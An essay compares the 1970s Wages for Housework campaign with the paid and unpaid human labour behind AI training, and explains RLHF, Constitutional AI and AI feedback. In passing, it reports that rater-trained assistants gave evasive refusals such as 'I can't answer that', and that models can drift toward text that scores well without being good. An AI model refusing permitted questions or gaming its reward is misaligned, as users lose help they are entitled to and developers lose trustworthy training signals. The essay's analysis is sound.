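# Wages for housework as a model for paying the hidden human labour behind AI

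## The campaign, the workers and the comparison

Wages for Housework is an international feminist campaign that began in 1972 and demanded payment for unpaid work in the home. Its members held that cooking, cleaning and raising children are work, that employers profit from it, and that the women who do it have a right to be paid. The movement was small, and most people who keep house are still unpaid.

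AI systems also depend on work that few people see. A chatbot gives usable answers partly because people have read its earlier answers and marked the better ones. A self-driving car recognises a cyclist because people drew boxes round cyclists in photographs. Some of these people are employees and many earn a small sum per task, while users who click thumbs-down under a bad answer earn nothing. Should AI companies or governments pay all these people on the same grounds that housewives gave when they demanded wages?

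The campaign's argument depends on two terms. Reproductive labour is the work of bearing, raising, feeding and caring for people, which keeps them able to work. Labour power, in Marxist theory, is a person's capacity to work, which the worker sells for a wage. On this view, a factory worker sells his employer the use of his strength and attention for a day. By evening he has used up both, and somebody has to restore them with dinner, clean clothes and a quiet house. The campaigners' central idea was that this person, usually a wife, produces labour power without a wage.

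### The campaign

Selma James, a former factory worker from Brooklyn who lived in London, first made the demand for wages for housework in March 1972, at a women's liberation conference in Manchester. It was one of six demands in a pamphlet she had written for the conference, according to Bishopsgate Institute's *Wages for Housework Campaign Archive*. The conference did not adopt it, and archivists at the London School of Economics record that later conferences of the British movement also rejected it.

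The idea started separately in Italy. Mariarosa Dalla Costa, an academic in Padua, came from *operaismo*, a Marxist current that based its politics on factory struggles. In June 1971 she called a meeting and circulated a paper on unpaid housework, urging women to find ways to "make it cost". In June 1972 she and James founded the International Feminist Collective in Padua with members of her own group, Brigitte Galtier from Paris, and Silvia Federici, an Italian living in New York. The campaign grew out of this Collective. Viewpoint Magazine's *Marxist Feminism of Rupture* (2020) traces its spread from there to London, Brooklyn, Toronto, Geneva, Germany and towns all over Italy.

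It is hard to say how many people the campaign involved. Emily Callaci, a historian at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, puts it at "never more than a few dozen members" in her 2025 history of the movement (quoted in Vincent, 2025, *The fight for wages for housework*). But according to a May Day booklet from Canada, held by the Rise Up Feminist Archive (2022), eighty-five women from six countries met for two days in Montreal to plan a common mobilisation. Dalla Costa, in her introduction to Biblioteche Civiche Padova's *Archive of the Feminist Struggle for Wages for Housework*, recalls that telegrams of solidarity later arrived from groups the campaign had never listed. The movement was small on any of these accounts, but probably larger than a few dozen people.

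The campaign demanded wages from the state, not from husbands. Quinlan (1975) wrote *Notice To All Governments*, a flyer for the opening of the campaign's Brooklyn office, on behalf of the women who clean the world's homes and factories and raise its next generation of workers. In March 1976 some 2,000 women met in Brussels for an international tribunal on crimes against women, and almost all of them voted for the campaign's resolution demanding wages for housework "from the governments of the world". The Italian groups saw first instalments of this wage in existing state payments, such as family allowances in Britain and France and welfare for mothers in the United States. Louise Toupin's history of the movement from 1972 to 1977 lists decent housing, free transport and daycare among its other aims. She points out that the activists asked for a wage for housework, not for housewives, so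 that a man who did the work could claim it too.

In New York, Wilmette Brown, a poet and former Black Panther, and Margaret Prescod, a community organiser from Barbados, founded Black Women for Wages for Housework. The group first met around a conference on welfare and announced itself in a 1976 flyer. State payment was already a practical question for its members, since many Black mothers lived on welfare and the Carter administration was planning to attach work requirements to it. *The Feminist Path of Margaret Prescod* (Callaci, 2025) describes how the two women took the issue to the 1977 National Women's Conference in Houston, together with Johnnie Tillmon and Beulah Sanders, leaders of the welfare rights movement. After several days of lobbying, the delegates resolved that homemakers who received payments should have "the dignity of having that payment called a wage, not welfare". No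 government acted on the resolution, and welfare shrank over the next two decades.

By then the network was breaking up. Dalla Costa blames political repression in Italy at the end of the 1970s. She adds that governments answered the women's movement with equal-opportunity policies, and that 1.5 million more Italian women took paid jobs between 1972 and 1979. The network also weakened because activists in Padua and Geneva shifted their effort from a domestic wage to public services, and because the working friendship between James and Dalla Costa ended in 1978 in a quarrel over who had written the movement's best-known essay. The sources do not show which cause mattered most, and Vincent complains that Callaci's book gives the failure only a few sentences and one short chapter.

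The London campaign never stopped. It lobbied the United Nations to have governments measure unpaid work, called a Global Women's Strike in 2000, and has asked for a "care income" since 2021. Federici's essays gained new readers in the 2010s among women who had careers and still did most of the housework. The largest development has been in India, where 13 states have introduced unconditional cash transfers to women since 2020, according to Kotiswaran's *India's Silent Revolution* (2026). The transfers reach about 120 million women and amount to between 5 and 12 per cent of average household income. The International Wages for Housework Campaign's *After more than 50 years of campaigning* (2025) welcomes them as the first payments on a debt. Kotiswaran supports the transfers but is more cautious, because only some states tie the money to care work and the women she studied did no less unpaid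 work after receiving it.

### The people behind AI systems

A data worker is anyone paid to label, write, rate or check material used to build or run AI systems. One person may fill several roles in a week.

| Role | One task |
|---|---|
| Annotator | Draws a box round each car in a street photograph, for software that steers a vehicle |
| Feedback rater | Reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one, so that the developer can train the model on the choice |
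| Red-teamer | Tries to coax a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions, and records what worked |
| Content moderator | Decides within seconds whether a violent video stays on a social network |
| Safety reviewer | Reads a passage that a model wrote and labels it as a threat, as encouragement to self-harm or as harmless |
| Expert grader | Uses a doctorate in chemistry to find the line at which a model's solution goes wrong |
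| Unpaid user | Clicks the thumbs-down button under a bad answer |

Developers describe the work in similar terms. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes a statement by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that its data workers choose preferred outputs, evaluate outputs against a broad range of criteria and attack the models to find weak points. The roles overlap most in work on harm. A "safety reviewer" is any data worker who looks for, labels or checks harmful model behaviour or content, so the term includes red-teamers and many content moderators. Unpaid users don't meet the definition of a data worker, since nobody pays them for their clicks. That also makes them the closest match to the housewife, at least in terms of wages.

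Most data workers don't deal directly with the company whose model they help to build. Instead, a vendor sells data work to the AI developer and hires or contracts with the people who do it. Aapti Institute's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a study of data work in Africa and Asia, distinguishes several arrangements. Vendors such as Sama, in Kenya and Uganda, employ people in offices, often on short contracts. Platforms such as Appen and Clickworker post small tasks for anyone who has registered. Microsoft runs its own platform, where its staff post tasks for workers recruited by outside vendors. In September 2025 Uber began a trial that let its drivers in 12 Indian cities label data through the company.

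Platform workers are usually contractors, whom the law treats as self-employed, and they usually have no minimum wage, sick pay or notice. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) reports that platforms there call them independent "work providers". In *An AI job boom?*, Yang (2026) found that platforms class workers in China and Australia as "users". Yang had spoken to ten people and was still doing fieldwork, so the finding shows that the practice exists but not how common it is.

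Head counts by role do not seem to exist. Aapti Institute writes of "millions" of workers, most of them in the Global South, and its one narrower figure is tens of thousands of content moderators in the Philippines who work for Western platforms. In the World Bank report *Working Without Borders*, Datta, Rong and colleagues (2023) estimated that between 154 million and 435 million people do online gig work. They combined data from websites and firms with a web survey in 17 countries, because they could find no reliable statistics. Their estimate includes people whose tasks have nothing to do with AI and leaves out data workers who are not online gig workers, such as Sama's office staff, so it is not an upper limit on the number of data workers. There is no figure for feedback raters, red-teamers, safety reviewers, expert graders or the users who send feedback. Yang's interviewees describe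 specialist tasks as rare and hard to get, which suggests that expert graders are few.

Findings about one role may also be wrong for another. Aapti Institute describes a typical data worker as between 20 and 35, often with a university degree and no suitable job at home. By contrast, *Decoding Alignment* reports that the feedback raters in a 2022 Anthropic study all lived in the United States and that about two-thirds were White. The same caution applies to psychological harm. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a paper on whether exhausted raters distort the training of models, notes that evidence of such harm comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, with little direct evidence on people who compare ordinary answers.

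### Five claims

The campaign's case, carried over to these workers, breaks down into five claims, which the following sections test in this order:

1. The work is necessary. Employers need housework done, and AI developers need human judgments.
2. The work is hidden, so the public credits the result to somebody or something else.
3. The work is unpaid or underpaid.
4. A wage would bring recognition and power as well as money.
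5. The people who do the work can make those who benefit from it pay.

In the extract from her book on Literary Hub, Callaci writes that few feminists in the 1970s women's movement disputed that housework was necessary, but many balked at the demand for money. With AI, the need for the work is in question. All of Yang's interviewees reported getting less work as AI advanced, and what remained was harder and took longer. Aapti Institute says developers who train on machine-made data still need people to check it. Both could be true for a while, and the strength of the comparison with housework depends on how long they remain true.

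The campaigners also offered an explanation for why housework went unseen. Federici (1975) argued in *Wages against Housework* that capital had denied the work a wage and turned it into an act of love, so that women themselves took it for part of their nature. This explanation fits users who click thumbs-down out of helpfulness better than it fits annotators, who know that drawing boxes is a job. If annotators' work is hidden, the cause must be something other than the lack of a wage. Yang's interviewees often could not tell which company they were labelling for.

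Underpayment is a less precise charge than non-payment because it depends on a standard of fair pay. Most of the people Yang interviewed earned six Australian dollars a day or less, while specialists in rich countries could make several hundred an hour, so no single judgment about pay will apply to the whole workforce.

The two cases differ most on recognition and power. Federici wrote that a wage at least recognises a person as a worker, who can then bargain over the terms. Data workers on the platforms already receive pay of a sort, but the platforms call them users. Recognition evidently depends on the kind of payment and the status that comes with it, as Prescod and Brown argued in Houston. Federici also wanted the wage as a first step towards refusing housework, whereas the data workers in Yang's interviews complain of too little work.

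Each campaigner could demand payment from a government that taxed the employers she believed profited from housework. An annotator in Nairobi who works through a vendor for a developer in California could make the same demand of at least two companies and two governments, and the government with the most power over the developer is not her own.

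## How the argument for housework wages works

Campaigners for housework wages built their case on Karl Marx's account of profit. Marx asked how an employer can pay the going price for everything he buys, including labour, and still make a profit. He answered that the employer buys labour power, or the capacity to work, by the day. The wage covers what workers need to live and raise children. They produce goods worth that much in part of the day, and the employer keeps what they produce in the rest. Surplus value is Marx's term for the value of this extra output.

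Dalla Costa and James (1972), in *The power of women and the subversion of the community*, asked who produces the labour power that the employer buys. Most of their argument is in a long essay that first appeared under Dalla Costa's name, and James wrote the introduction. In 1975 the campaign's British and Paduan groups said the two women had written it together.

Their answer was the housewife, whose work does more than restore a tired man each evening. James pointed out that the capacity to work exists only in a living person, so somebody first has to carry a child for nine months, then feed, clothe and train it. Marx left most of this out. He equated the labour needed to produce labour power with the labour needed to produce the goods a worker consumes, so he counted the labour of making flour but not the labour of baking with it at home. Hensman (2026), a Marxist writer on labour, calls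 his account "confused and self-contradictory".

When an employer buys a worker's capacity to work, he also benefits from the housework that sustains it. Dalla Costa (1971), in *Women and the Subversion of the Community*, concluded that the wage "commanded a larger amount of labour than appeared in factory bargaining". A union that negotiates a forty-hour week for a married man bargains over those forty hours, but not over the hours his wife spends making him fit to work them.

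A housewife's work goes unmentioned because she has no wage, which makes it look like a personal service to her husband alone. His employer sees that he arrives fed and rested but overlooks her part in it.

Dalla Costa added that because housework is unpaid, nobody has a reason to shorten the hours it takes. She thought that even the best-equipped American kitchens used nineteenth-century technology. A washing machine can reduce the time spent on laundry, but no machine can look after a child. She also thought the family helps employers by taking in the people they lay off in a slump.

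Despite this analysis, she was wary of demanding wages when she drafted the essay in June 1971. She feared that the demand would fix women more firmly in the role of housewife, and doubted that it could mobilise anyone in Italy. Some in the movement expected the state to buy women off with seven or eight pounds a month. According to a later footnote, the needs of working-class women and the movement's growing confidence had removed many of these doubts. By 1975 the campaign's groups were describing the demand as the logical outcome of the analysis. It looks more like a tactical choice, because somebody could accept the whole analysis of who benefits from housework and still prefer to campaign for nurseries or shorter hours.

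### The reply to Carol Lopate

In 1974 the magazine *Liberation* published an article by Carol Lopate against pay for housework. Federici and Nicole Cox wrote a reply, which the magazine rejected and Falling Wall Press published as *Counter planning from the kitchen* (1975).

Lopate thought the demand suited Italy, where most women stayed at home, better than the United States, where more than half had jobs. She also thought that schools, nurseries, television and household machines had relieved mothers of much of their work. Cox and Federici answered that a job outside the home had never freed women from housework, and that day care only gave them time for more work.

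They also argued that leaving housework unpaid weakens the position of people in paid jobs. A man whose wife and children live on his pay can't easily refuse a bad job or ask for part-time hours, so their dependence makes him easier to control. Women who are used to working for nothing, and who badly need money of their own, will accept low pay when they do find jobs. On this account, employers gain both from the housework and from the weak position of the people who do it.

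Lopate also saw the home as the one place in capitalist life where people could serve each other out of love. Her moral objection was that payment might spoil it. Cox and Federici, who thought love disguised the work, replied that their mothers would have been less bitter and less dependent with some money of their own.

They also argued that a housewife's claim to a wage gets its force from the struggle against work and "the power to withhold it", which they thought decided how societies share out wealth. They did not see the wage as a reward for being productive, since Marx had called it a misfortune to be a productive worker. They counted shorter hours and better public services as wage gains too, and said their aim was "to be priceless, to price ourselves out of the market". They refused on principle to suggest rates or payment systems, which they considered the Treasury's problem, so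 their argument leaves open how large the employer's gain might be.

### A toy example

In an invented example, a worker produces goods worth 200 a day, after the cost of materials, and earns 100. Somebody at home does 60 worth of unpaid cooking, washing and cleaning, which keeps the worker fit to work. If the household had to buy those services, the worker would need to earn 160 to arrive at work in the same condition.

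| | Unpaid housework | Bought housework |
|---|---|---|
| Worker produces | 200 | 200 |
| Wage | 100 | 160 |
| Employer's surplus | 100 | 40 |
| Full cost of keeping the worker fit | 160 | 160 |

The worker's upkeep costs 160 in both columns, but somebody at home bears 60 of it in the left-hand column and the employer bears that 60 in the right-hand column. Marx had already argued in *Capital Volume One* that surplus grows when labour power becomes cheaper to produce, though he had in mind cheaper food and clothing. Jean Gardiner, a Marxist feminist, came closest to including housework in the same calculation. She wrote in a 1975 passage, which Meeùs reproduces in *Jean Gardiner, « Women's Domestic Labour », 1975*, that a household can reach a given standard of living with more wages and less housework, or with less wages and more housework. The part of the working day that pays for the worker's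 keep can therefore vary.

There is some evidence of this trade-off between wages and housework. According to Historical Materialism's *Wage Labour* (1977), Hensman observed that women in India did more housework where wages were lower. They collected wheat from the ration shop, took it to the mill and made the flour into chapatis, and cleaning took longer because their homes had no proper floors. This shows that housework makes up for low wages, but not that wages would rise if the women stopped doing it.

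The example also leaves out the housewife's own keep. Seccombe pointed out in *The Housewife and Her Labour under Capitalism* (1974) that a husband's wage already has to feed and clothe his wife. He argued that if employers paid her share separately, the total would not rise by "one penny". Suppose 40 of the husband's wage of 100 pays for her keep. If she leaves and supports herself, he needs 60 for his own goods and 60 for bought services, a total of 120, and the employer's surplus falls only to 80. The employer's gain from her work is then 20, the cost of buying the services minus the cost of her keep. The gain is 60 only if the household goes on supporting her after she stops doing the housework.

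Whatever the right figure, the example suggests that any kind of unpaid work can be examined by asking who would have to pay, and how much, if it stopped. This withdrawal test draws on James's remark that if women's production is vital to capitalism, then "refusing to work, is a fundamental lever of social power".

The effect of stopping housework depends on how many people stop. If one housewife does, her husband eats in the canteen and washes his own shirts, and his employer notices nothing. If all housewives do, employers face a tired workforce with a strong reason to demand higher pay.

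Whether withdrawing labour wins a wage also depends on the available substitutes. Leopoldina Fortunati, a founder of the Padua group, argued that women in the 1960s and 1970s were already withdrawing part of their work by having fewer children. *Silvia Federici on The Arcana of Reproduction* (Federici, 2025) retells her argument that the falling birth rate forced employers to accept migrants. Migration had other causes too, and the retelling offers no way to separate them. But if Fortunati was right, a real withdrawal of reproductive labour hurt employers and still won no wage, because they could hire adults raised by families in other countries. An employer has no reason to pay more for a service than the cheapest substitute costs, which limits what workers can get.

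### Does housework create value?

The withdrawal test doesn't depend on Marx's theory of value, and it applies to a chatbot user's clicks as easily as to cooking. But the campaign's critics on the left mostly wanted to know whether Marx's theory covered housework. In *Beyond the Domestic Labour Debate*, Molyneux counted more than fifty articles on domestic labour in the British and American socialist press in under a decade.

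The argument was about the distinction between use value and exchange value. A loaf that a mother bakes for her family has use value because people can eat it. A loaf that a baker sells also has exchange value because he can trade it for money. When Marxists say that labour "creates value", they mean exchange value.

Dalla Costa took the boldest position, insisting in a footnote for English readers that housework is "productive in the Marxian sense, that is, is producing surplus value". Coulson, Magas and Wainwright, in *The Housewife and Her Labour under Capitalism*, a 1975 critique of Seccombe, held that it creates no value at all. They agreed that housework is necessary and that the housewife "is no parasite", but pointed out that her family consumes what she makes, whereas a shoemaker who also works alone sells his shoes. Hensman (2021) objects that if only wage labour created value,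 then millions of farmers and artisans would create none. This is a good reply to the view that only wage labour creates value, but it has less force against the view that only labour producing goods for sale does, since farmers sell their wheat.

The campaign argued that housework does end in a sale, because it produces workers, who sell their labour. Federici, following Fortunati, adds that housework generates value because employers can extract more from a worker whom someone has fed and helped to rest. This is a good reason to think employers benefit from housework, but by the same reasoning sleep would be productive labour, which few people would accept. Cox and Federici accepted something close to this consequence, and wanted capital to pay for every moment of life spent in its service. That claim is too broad to provide a measure for housework in particular.

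Gardiner raised a different objection in *Women's Domestic Labour*, which is that Marx's theory needs people to be able to change trades. If shoemakers earned less than tailors for the same effort, some would take up tailoring until the rewards evened out. A wife can't leave housework in this way, so nothing makes the price of labour power reflect the hours she works.

Seccombe took a position between the two camps. He thought that housework creates value, since it goes into labour power, which is sold, but only as much value as the housewife's keep costs. She also does not deal directly with an employer. In his terms, capitalism oppresses her without exploiting her, because nobody extracts a surplus from her work. He accused Dalla Costa and James of writing "productive" when they meant "indispensable". The charge seems fair, because they make a strong case that employers depend on housework,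 but their footnote only asserts that it is productive.

Kintominas (2025) argues in *The Lost Manifestos on Social Reproduction* that the debate got caught up in technicalities and lost sight of the political point. She quotes the political theorist Kathi Weeks, who described it as a contest to find the one passage in Marx that would settle the matter. Some scholars still defend the campaign's side. Mezzadri (2019) argues in *On the value of social reproduction* that understanding informal labour today requires treating reproductive work as value-producing. The economist Kirstin Munro disagrees with the campaign and considers it "more or less a settled matter" that housework does not directly produce surplus value. In *The Capitalist Form of Household Production*, Munro (2025) adds that her students find this upsetting because "value" and "productive" sound like praise. Marx did not use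 these terms as praise, and a housewife whose work creates no "value" in his sense may still save somebody a great deal of money.

### Who keeps the gain

In her more damaging objection, Munro grants that housework and public services let households live on more than their wages can buy, but she denies that wages must therefore be lower than they would otherwise be. Whether they are lower is a question of fact, which she thinks no general theory can answer.

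In the toy example, the wage might therefore stay at 100 when the housework stops. The worker would then live worse, and the 60 would have been a benefit to the household. Suppose a married man and a bachelor work the same shift and both earn 100. The bachelor buys his meals or cooks them after work. The married man gets 60 worth of services for whatever he spends on his wife's keep, but his employer pays him no less than the bachelor. The French feminist Christine Delphy concluded from such cases that it is husbands who exploit housewives. She pointed out, in an argument that Molyneux summarises, that launderettes, restaurants and nurseries pay their staff for the same work. The comparison doesn't refute the campaign, whose claim concerns the general level of wages, but it does show that an employer's gain needs separate evidence.

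Losing free housework could raise or lower wages. *Why Labor Power Is Not a Commodity*, a 2026 conference paper, rejects the idea that the cost of a worker's upkeep sets the wage. It argues that households decide how many hours to sell by weighing the hourly rate against what they could do with the time at home. If so, a household that lost its free housework might sell fewer hours in order to cook and clean, which would make labour scarcer and raise wages. Or it might sell more hours to pay for meals and childcare, which would push wages down.

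Even where employers do pay less, they may not keep the difference, because competition can push them to pass it on to customers as lower prices. The state also gains from housework, since it would otherwise face demands for more nurseries and more care for old people. Child-rearing benefits the widest group, because nobody can know in advance who will employ the children. Molyneux complained that the debate had focused on the husband's dinner and neglected the work of raising the next generation.

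Lopate raised a version of this problem when she warned that other workers would pay for housework wages. Cox and Federici called this defeatism and said those workers could fight back if employers tried to cut their wages to cover the cost. They were right that bargaining power affects who bears a cost, but their reply doesn't show that employers had the gain in the first place. A demand on the state avoids some of this difficulty, because the state can tax gains wherever they end up. Zelleke (2022), in *Wages for Housework*, reads the campaign as an implicit case for a basic income.

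### Necessity and exploitation

The campaign gave two reasons for payment and rarely separated them. The first was necessity. Cox and Federici wrote that the hidden work of millions of women stands behind every factory, school, office and mine. The second was exploitation, meaning that somebody gains from the work without giving back what it is worth.

Whether housework is necessary and whether it is exploited are separate questions. A self-employed plumber who lives alone must eat to work, so his cooking is necessary, but nobody exploits him when he does it. Dalla Costa thought that nobody needs to iron sheets every day. If a wife irons them every week because her husband likes them smooth, he still benefits from her unpaid labour.

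Showing that something is necessary isn't enough to set its price. Every factory needs air, but air is free because it is plentiful and nobody can withhold it. In the toy example, production would stop without the worker, and it would also stop if nobody kept the worker fit. If people were entitled to everything that couldn't be produced without them, the worker and the housewife could each claim all 200, and their claims would add up to twice what exists. The exploitation argument at least gives a figure to argue about. That figure is 60 on the simple version, 20 after subtracting the housewife's keep, and zero by Seccombe's reckoning.

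The history of paid housework shows that doing necessary work does little to raise wages. Kintominas cites the activist and scholar Angela Davis, who wrote in 1981 that Black women in the United States had received wages for housework for decades. Their work was as necessary as a housewife's. Federici writes that migrant domestic workers are still struggling for recognition as workers.

How much people can get paid for necessary work depends on whether they can stop doing it and how quickly someone else can take over. A mother is very hard to replace, but she can't go on strike against a hungry baby, so his need for her weakens her bargaining position. A feedback rater can stop at any time without hurting anyone she loves, but the developer loses nothing if the vendor finds another rater by the afternoon.

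## Whether AI developers need this labour

Losing all its feedback raters at once would matter more to a developer than losing one, and how much more depends on how the developer uses their ratings.

### From a rating to a model

The classic description of this labour is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The researchers wanted to turn GPT-3, a model that had learned to predict the next word on a web page, into one that followed instructions. They hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked the model's own answers to about 33,000 prompts, comparing four to nine answers at a time. A full ranking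 of nine answers contains 36 comparisons between pairs.

The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate AI system that gives any answer a score. A good reward model predicts which of two answers a rater would choose. If it gives answer A the score rA and answer B the score rB, then:

chance that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

Equal scores give a chance of 50 per cent. If A scores 1 and B scores 0, the chance is 73 per cent, and a gap of 3 makes it 95 per cent. The chance depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to every score would not change it.

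When a rater prefers A to B, the training procedure raises A's score and lowers B's, and the adjustment is larger if the reward model's prediction was wrong. Suppose the model gives A a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. A rater who picks A moves the scores in proportion to the remaining 27 per cent. A rater who picks B moves them nearly three times as much, in proportion to 73 per cent. If 73 of every 100 raters prefer A, the gap between the scores settles close to 1.

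In the last stage, called reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The researchers added a penalty for straying too far from the starting model, because a language model can otherwise drift towards text that scores well without being good. This stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels, since the reward model scored the answers in place of the raters.

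The contractors preferred the result, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons, and even preferred a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. But it mattered little which contractors did the rating. Any two of them agreed about 73 per cent of the time, and people who had supplied no training data liked InstructGPT about as much. Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of the contractors. These models predicted those contractors' choices 72.4 per cent of the time and the remaining contractors' choices 69.6 per cent of the time.

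Developers can also store raters' comparisons and reuse them in later training runs, whereas a dinner feeds a worker for one evening. The comparisons do become less useful, however. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a Google study of AI and human feedback, explains that a reward model goes stale as training proceeds because the language model's answers increasingly differ from the ones the raters compared.

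### What people do now

Choosing between two chatbot answers is now only one part of the work. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists data that the company and its vendors created, including examples of office work by "experienced professionals". It also lists conversations from users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex who have not opted out, and material that three earlier OpenAI models generated. OpenAI does not give the proportions, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each source contributed to the model.

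Much of the expert work goes into rubrics, which are lists of criteria for marking answers to one task. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to grade legal answers, legal benchmarks and teaching tools have converged since 2025 on the same design, in which an expert writes the rubric and an AI system checks answers against it. A lawyer writing a rubric for a question about a broken lease might give one point for finding the notice period and another for naming the right remedy. The AI system can then mark thousands of answers without her, so the developer needs far fewer hours of human work per answer than it did with raters in 2022.

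Some evaluation designs involve experts more directly in the marking. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a set of professional tasks, experts mark some answers and the AI judge receives those marks as examples, because an AI judge working from AI-written criteria may reward answers that resemble its own style.

Demand for experts seems to be growing. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters such as Mercor place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI developers, and that experts make up 30 per cent of participants on Prolific, a British data-work platform. "Data annotator" also ranks fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing jobs in the United States. Yang's interviewees, by contrast, described a shrinking workload. But they mostly did general tasks, so work could be growing for American specialists while it shrinks for them.

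Developers also need tests for agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a document on the model's abilities and risks, describes a test in which the model receives a set of RNA sequences with scores and has to design better ones. Dyno Therapeutics grades the designs with the rubric it uses for people and compares them with the work of 57 specialists it has tested since 2018. Those specialists did the task once, and developers can keep comparing models with their results.

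Red-teaming now combines people and machines. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that human experts and outside testers looked for gaps in the model's safeguards. OpenAI says it also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat those safeguards. Ordinary crowd workers still do some of this testing, according to a passage from the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that compares companies' policies.

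It is harder to find out who reads the conversations that automatic filters flag. Anthropic uses classifiers, small models that screen requests as they arrive, to guard against help with biological weapons. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse more with users the company has flagged as high risk. There seem to be no public counts of the people who check such flags.

### The case against necessity

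In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tried to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They wrote 16 principles in ordinary English. They gave a model prompts that invited harmful answers, had it criticise and rewrite each answer according to a principle, and trained a new model on the rewritten answers. For the reward model, they had an AI system choose the less harmful of two answers, again following a principle. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give.

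This procedure produced 182,831 comparisons about harm. Human judges preferred the resulting assistant to ones the company had trained on human labels for harm. The AI feedback also corrected a fault that the human labels had introduced. Earlier raters had chosen whichever answer seemed more harmless, which rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". To change what human raters reward, a developer has to write new instructions and collect new ratings, whereas with a written list of principles it can edit a sentence and run the model again.

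Bai and colleagues replaced only part of the human work. They still relied on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, which made up over 40 per cent of the comparisons used to train the reward model. People also wrote 42,496 of the prompts meant to elicit harmful responses, and crowd workers made more than 18,000 further comparisons to evaluate the models.

Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on human preferences and another on an AI system's preferences, used each to train a language model, and asked people to judge the answers. People preferred the model with AI feedback to the one with human feedback 50 per cent of the time on summaries and 52 per cent on helpful conversation, effectively a tie. On conversations that might turn harmful, they rated 88 per cent of the answers from the model with AI feedback harmless, against 76 per cent for the model with human feedback and 64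 per cent for a model trained only to imitate examples. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones, and found that combining the two kinds of feedback did not improve on human feedback alone.

Some training needs no human opinion. A program can check whether an answer to a maths problem matches the known solution, or whether code passes its tests, and developers now use many rewards of this kind. In some fields, models have also overtaken the experts who might grade them. On a virology test that uses images, experts averaged 0.22 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic ran only automated tests on Opus 5 for chemical and biological risks, with no expert red-teaming or trials with human participants, because it judged that the model was no more capable than its existing model Claude Mythos 5.

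Research on working conditions also gives a reason to doubt that raters are necessary. For *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) studied three platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina, reading 210 sets of task instructions and interviewing 55 workers, managers and clients. They found that clients used the instructions to impose their own ways of classifying things, and that poverty left workers little choice but to obey. The researchers object to this on the workers' behalf, but it also makes the workers easier to replace, because a client who wants people to apply a rulebook without questioning it can give the same rulebook to an AI system.

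Human ratings are also an imperfect standard. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) collects evidence that people overestimate how factual assertive answers are and prefer answers that agree with them, and that AI judges share several such biases. AI systems can already work well alongside human markers. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) used student answers in economics and medicine to test what happens when an AI system replaces one human in a group of markers. It measured whether the group agreed more or less, and by this measure AI could replace a human on 91 of 103 criteria. The test was generous, because a criterion counted if agreement rose with at least one combination of model, prompt and missing marker, and the other markers were still human.

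### Where AI feedback falls short

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the company Skywork AI, tested how much a reward model improved when AI judges or people checked the new comparisons before training. The model began with an average of 71.0 points on a set of benchmarks. Its score rose by 0.1 points when AI judges did the checking and by 2.3 points when people did.

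| Who checked the comparisons | Points gained |
|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 0.1 |
| People who saw only the conversation and the two answers | 0.4 |
| People who also had AI-written notes on what a good answer needed | 1.1 |
| People with the notes, search engines, AI assistants and a strict protocol | 3.2 |

The three groups of comparisons differed by up to 0.6 points before people checked them, so the 0.4 in the second row could be chance. People who glanced at two answers and picked one may have contributed no more than the AI judges did. The large gain came from people who looked up facts, had an assistant run the code and then took responsibility for the verdict.

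Liu and colleagues then looked for comparisons that the reward model got wrong, found similar ones in a large pool and had AI judges label them, with the human verdicts as examples. The examples added 0.9 points to what the judges achieved alone. After eight rounds the researchers stopped using people, and automatic checks produced a final set of 26 million comparisons. They suspect that weak AI judges explain part of the gap between human and AI checking, and the judges available to a developer in late 2026 are considerably stronger. The 2.3 points therefore more likely overstate than understate what people would add today.

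Questions of taste are harder for AI judges. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collects human choices about where to place an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. At first a small open model, Qwen3-8B, predicted these choices worse than every other model in the comparison. After training on the human choices, it beat the leading models, which had been given only instructions. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), an AI system used some of a person's choices between two descriptions to predict that person's other choices. It was right 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers considered this too low to replace human evaluation.

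There is reason to expect this pattern, because a maths problem has a right answer whether or not anyone is asked, while the right answer to a question about what people like depends on their preferences. An AI system may predict those preferences very well, but somebody has to ask people again to check whether the predictions still hold.

The evidence on whether AI can replace expert markers is mixed. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, an AI judge's average mark was within 0.01 points of the average from human reviewers who did not know who had written the answers. But compared with the expert who had set the tasks, the judge was an acceptable substitute on answers by people and failed on answers by AI systems, which are the ones a developer mainly wants marked. The correlation between its marks for correctness and the human marks was 0.76 on the human answers and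 0.62 on the AI ones. The sample of reviewers was too small for a firm conclusion, and the judge was a small model, GPT-5.4-mini.

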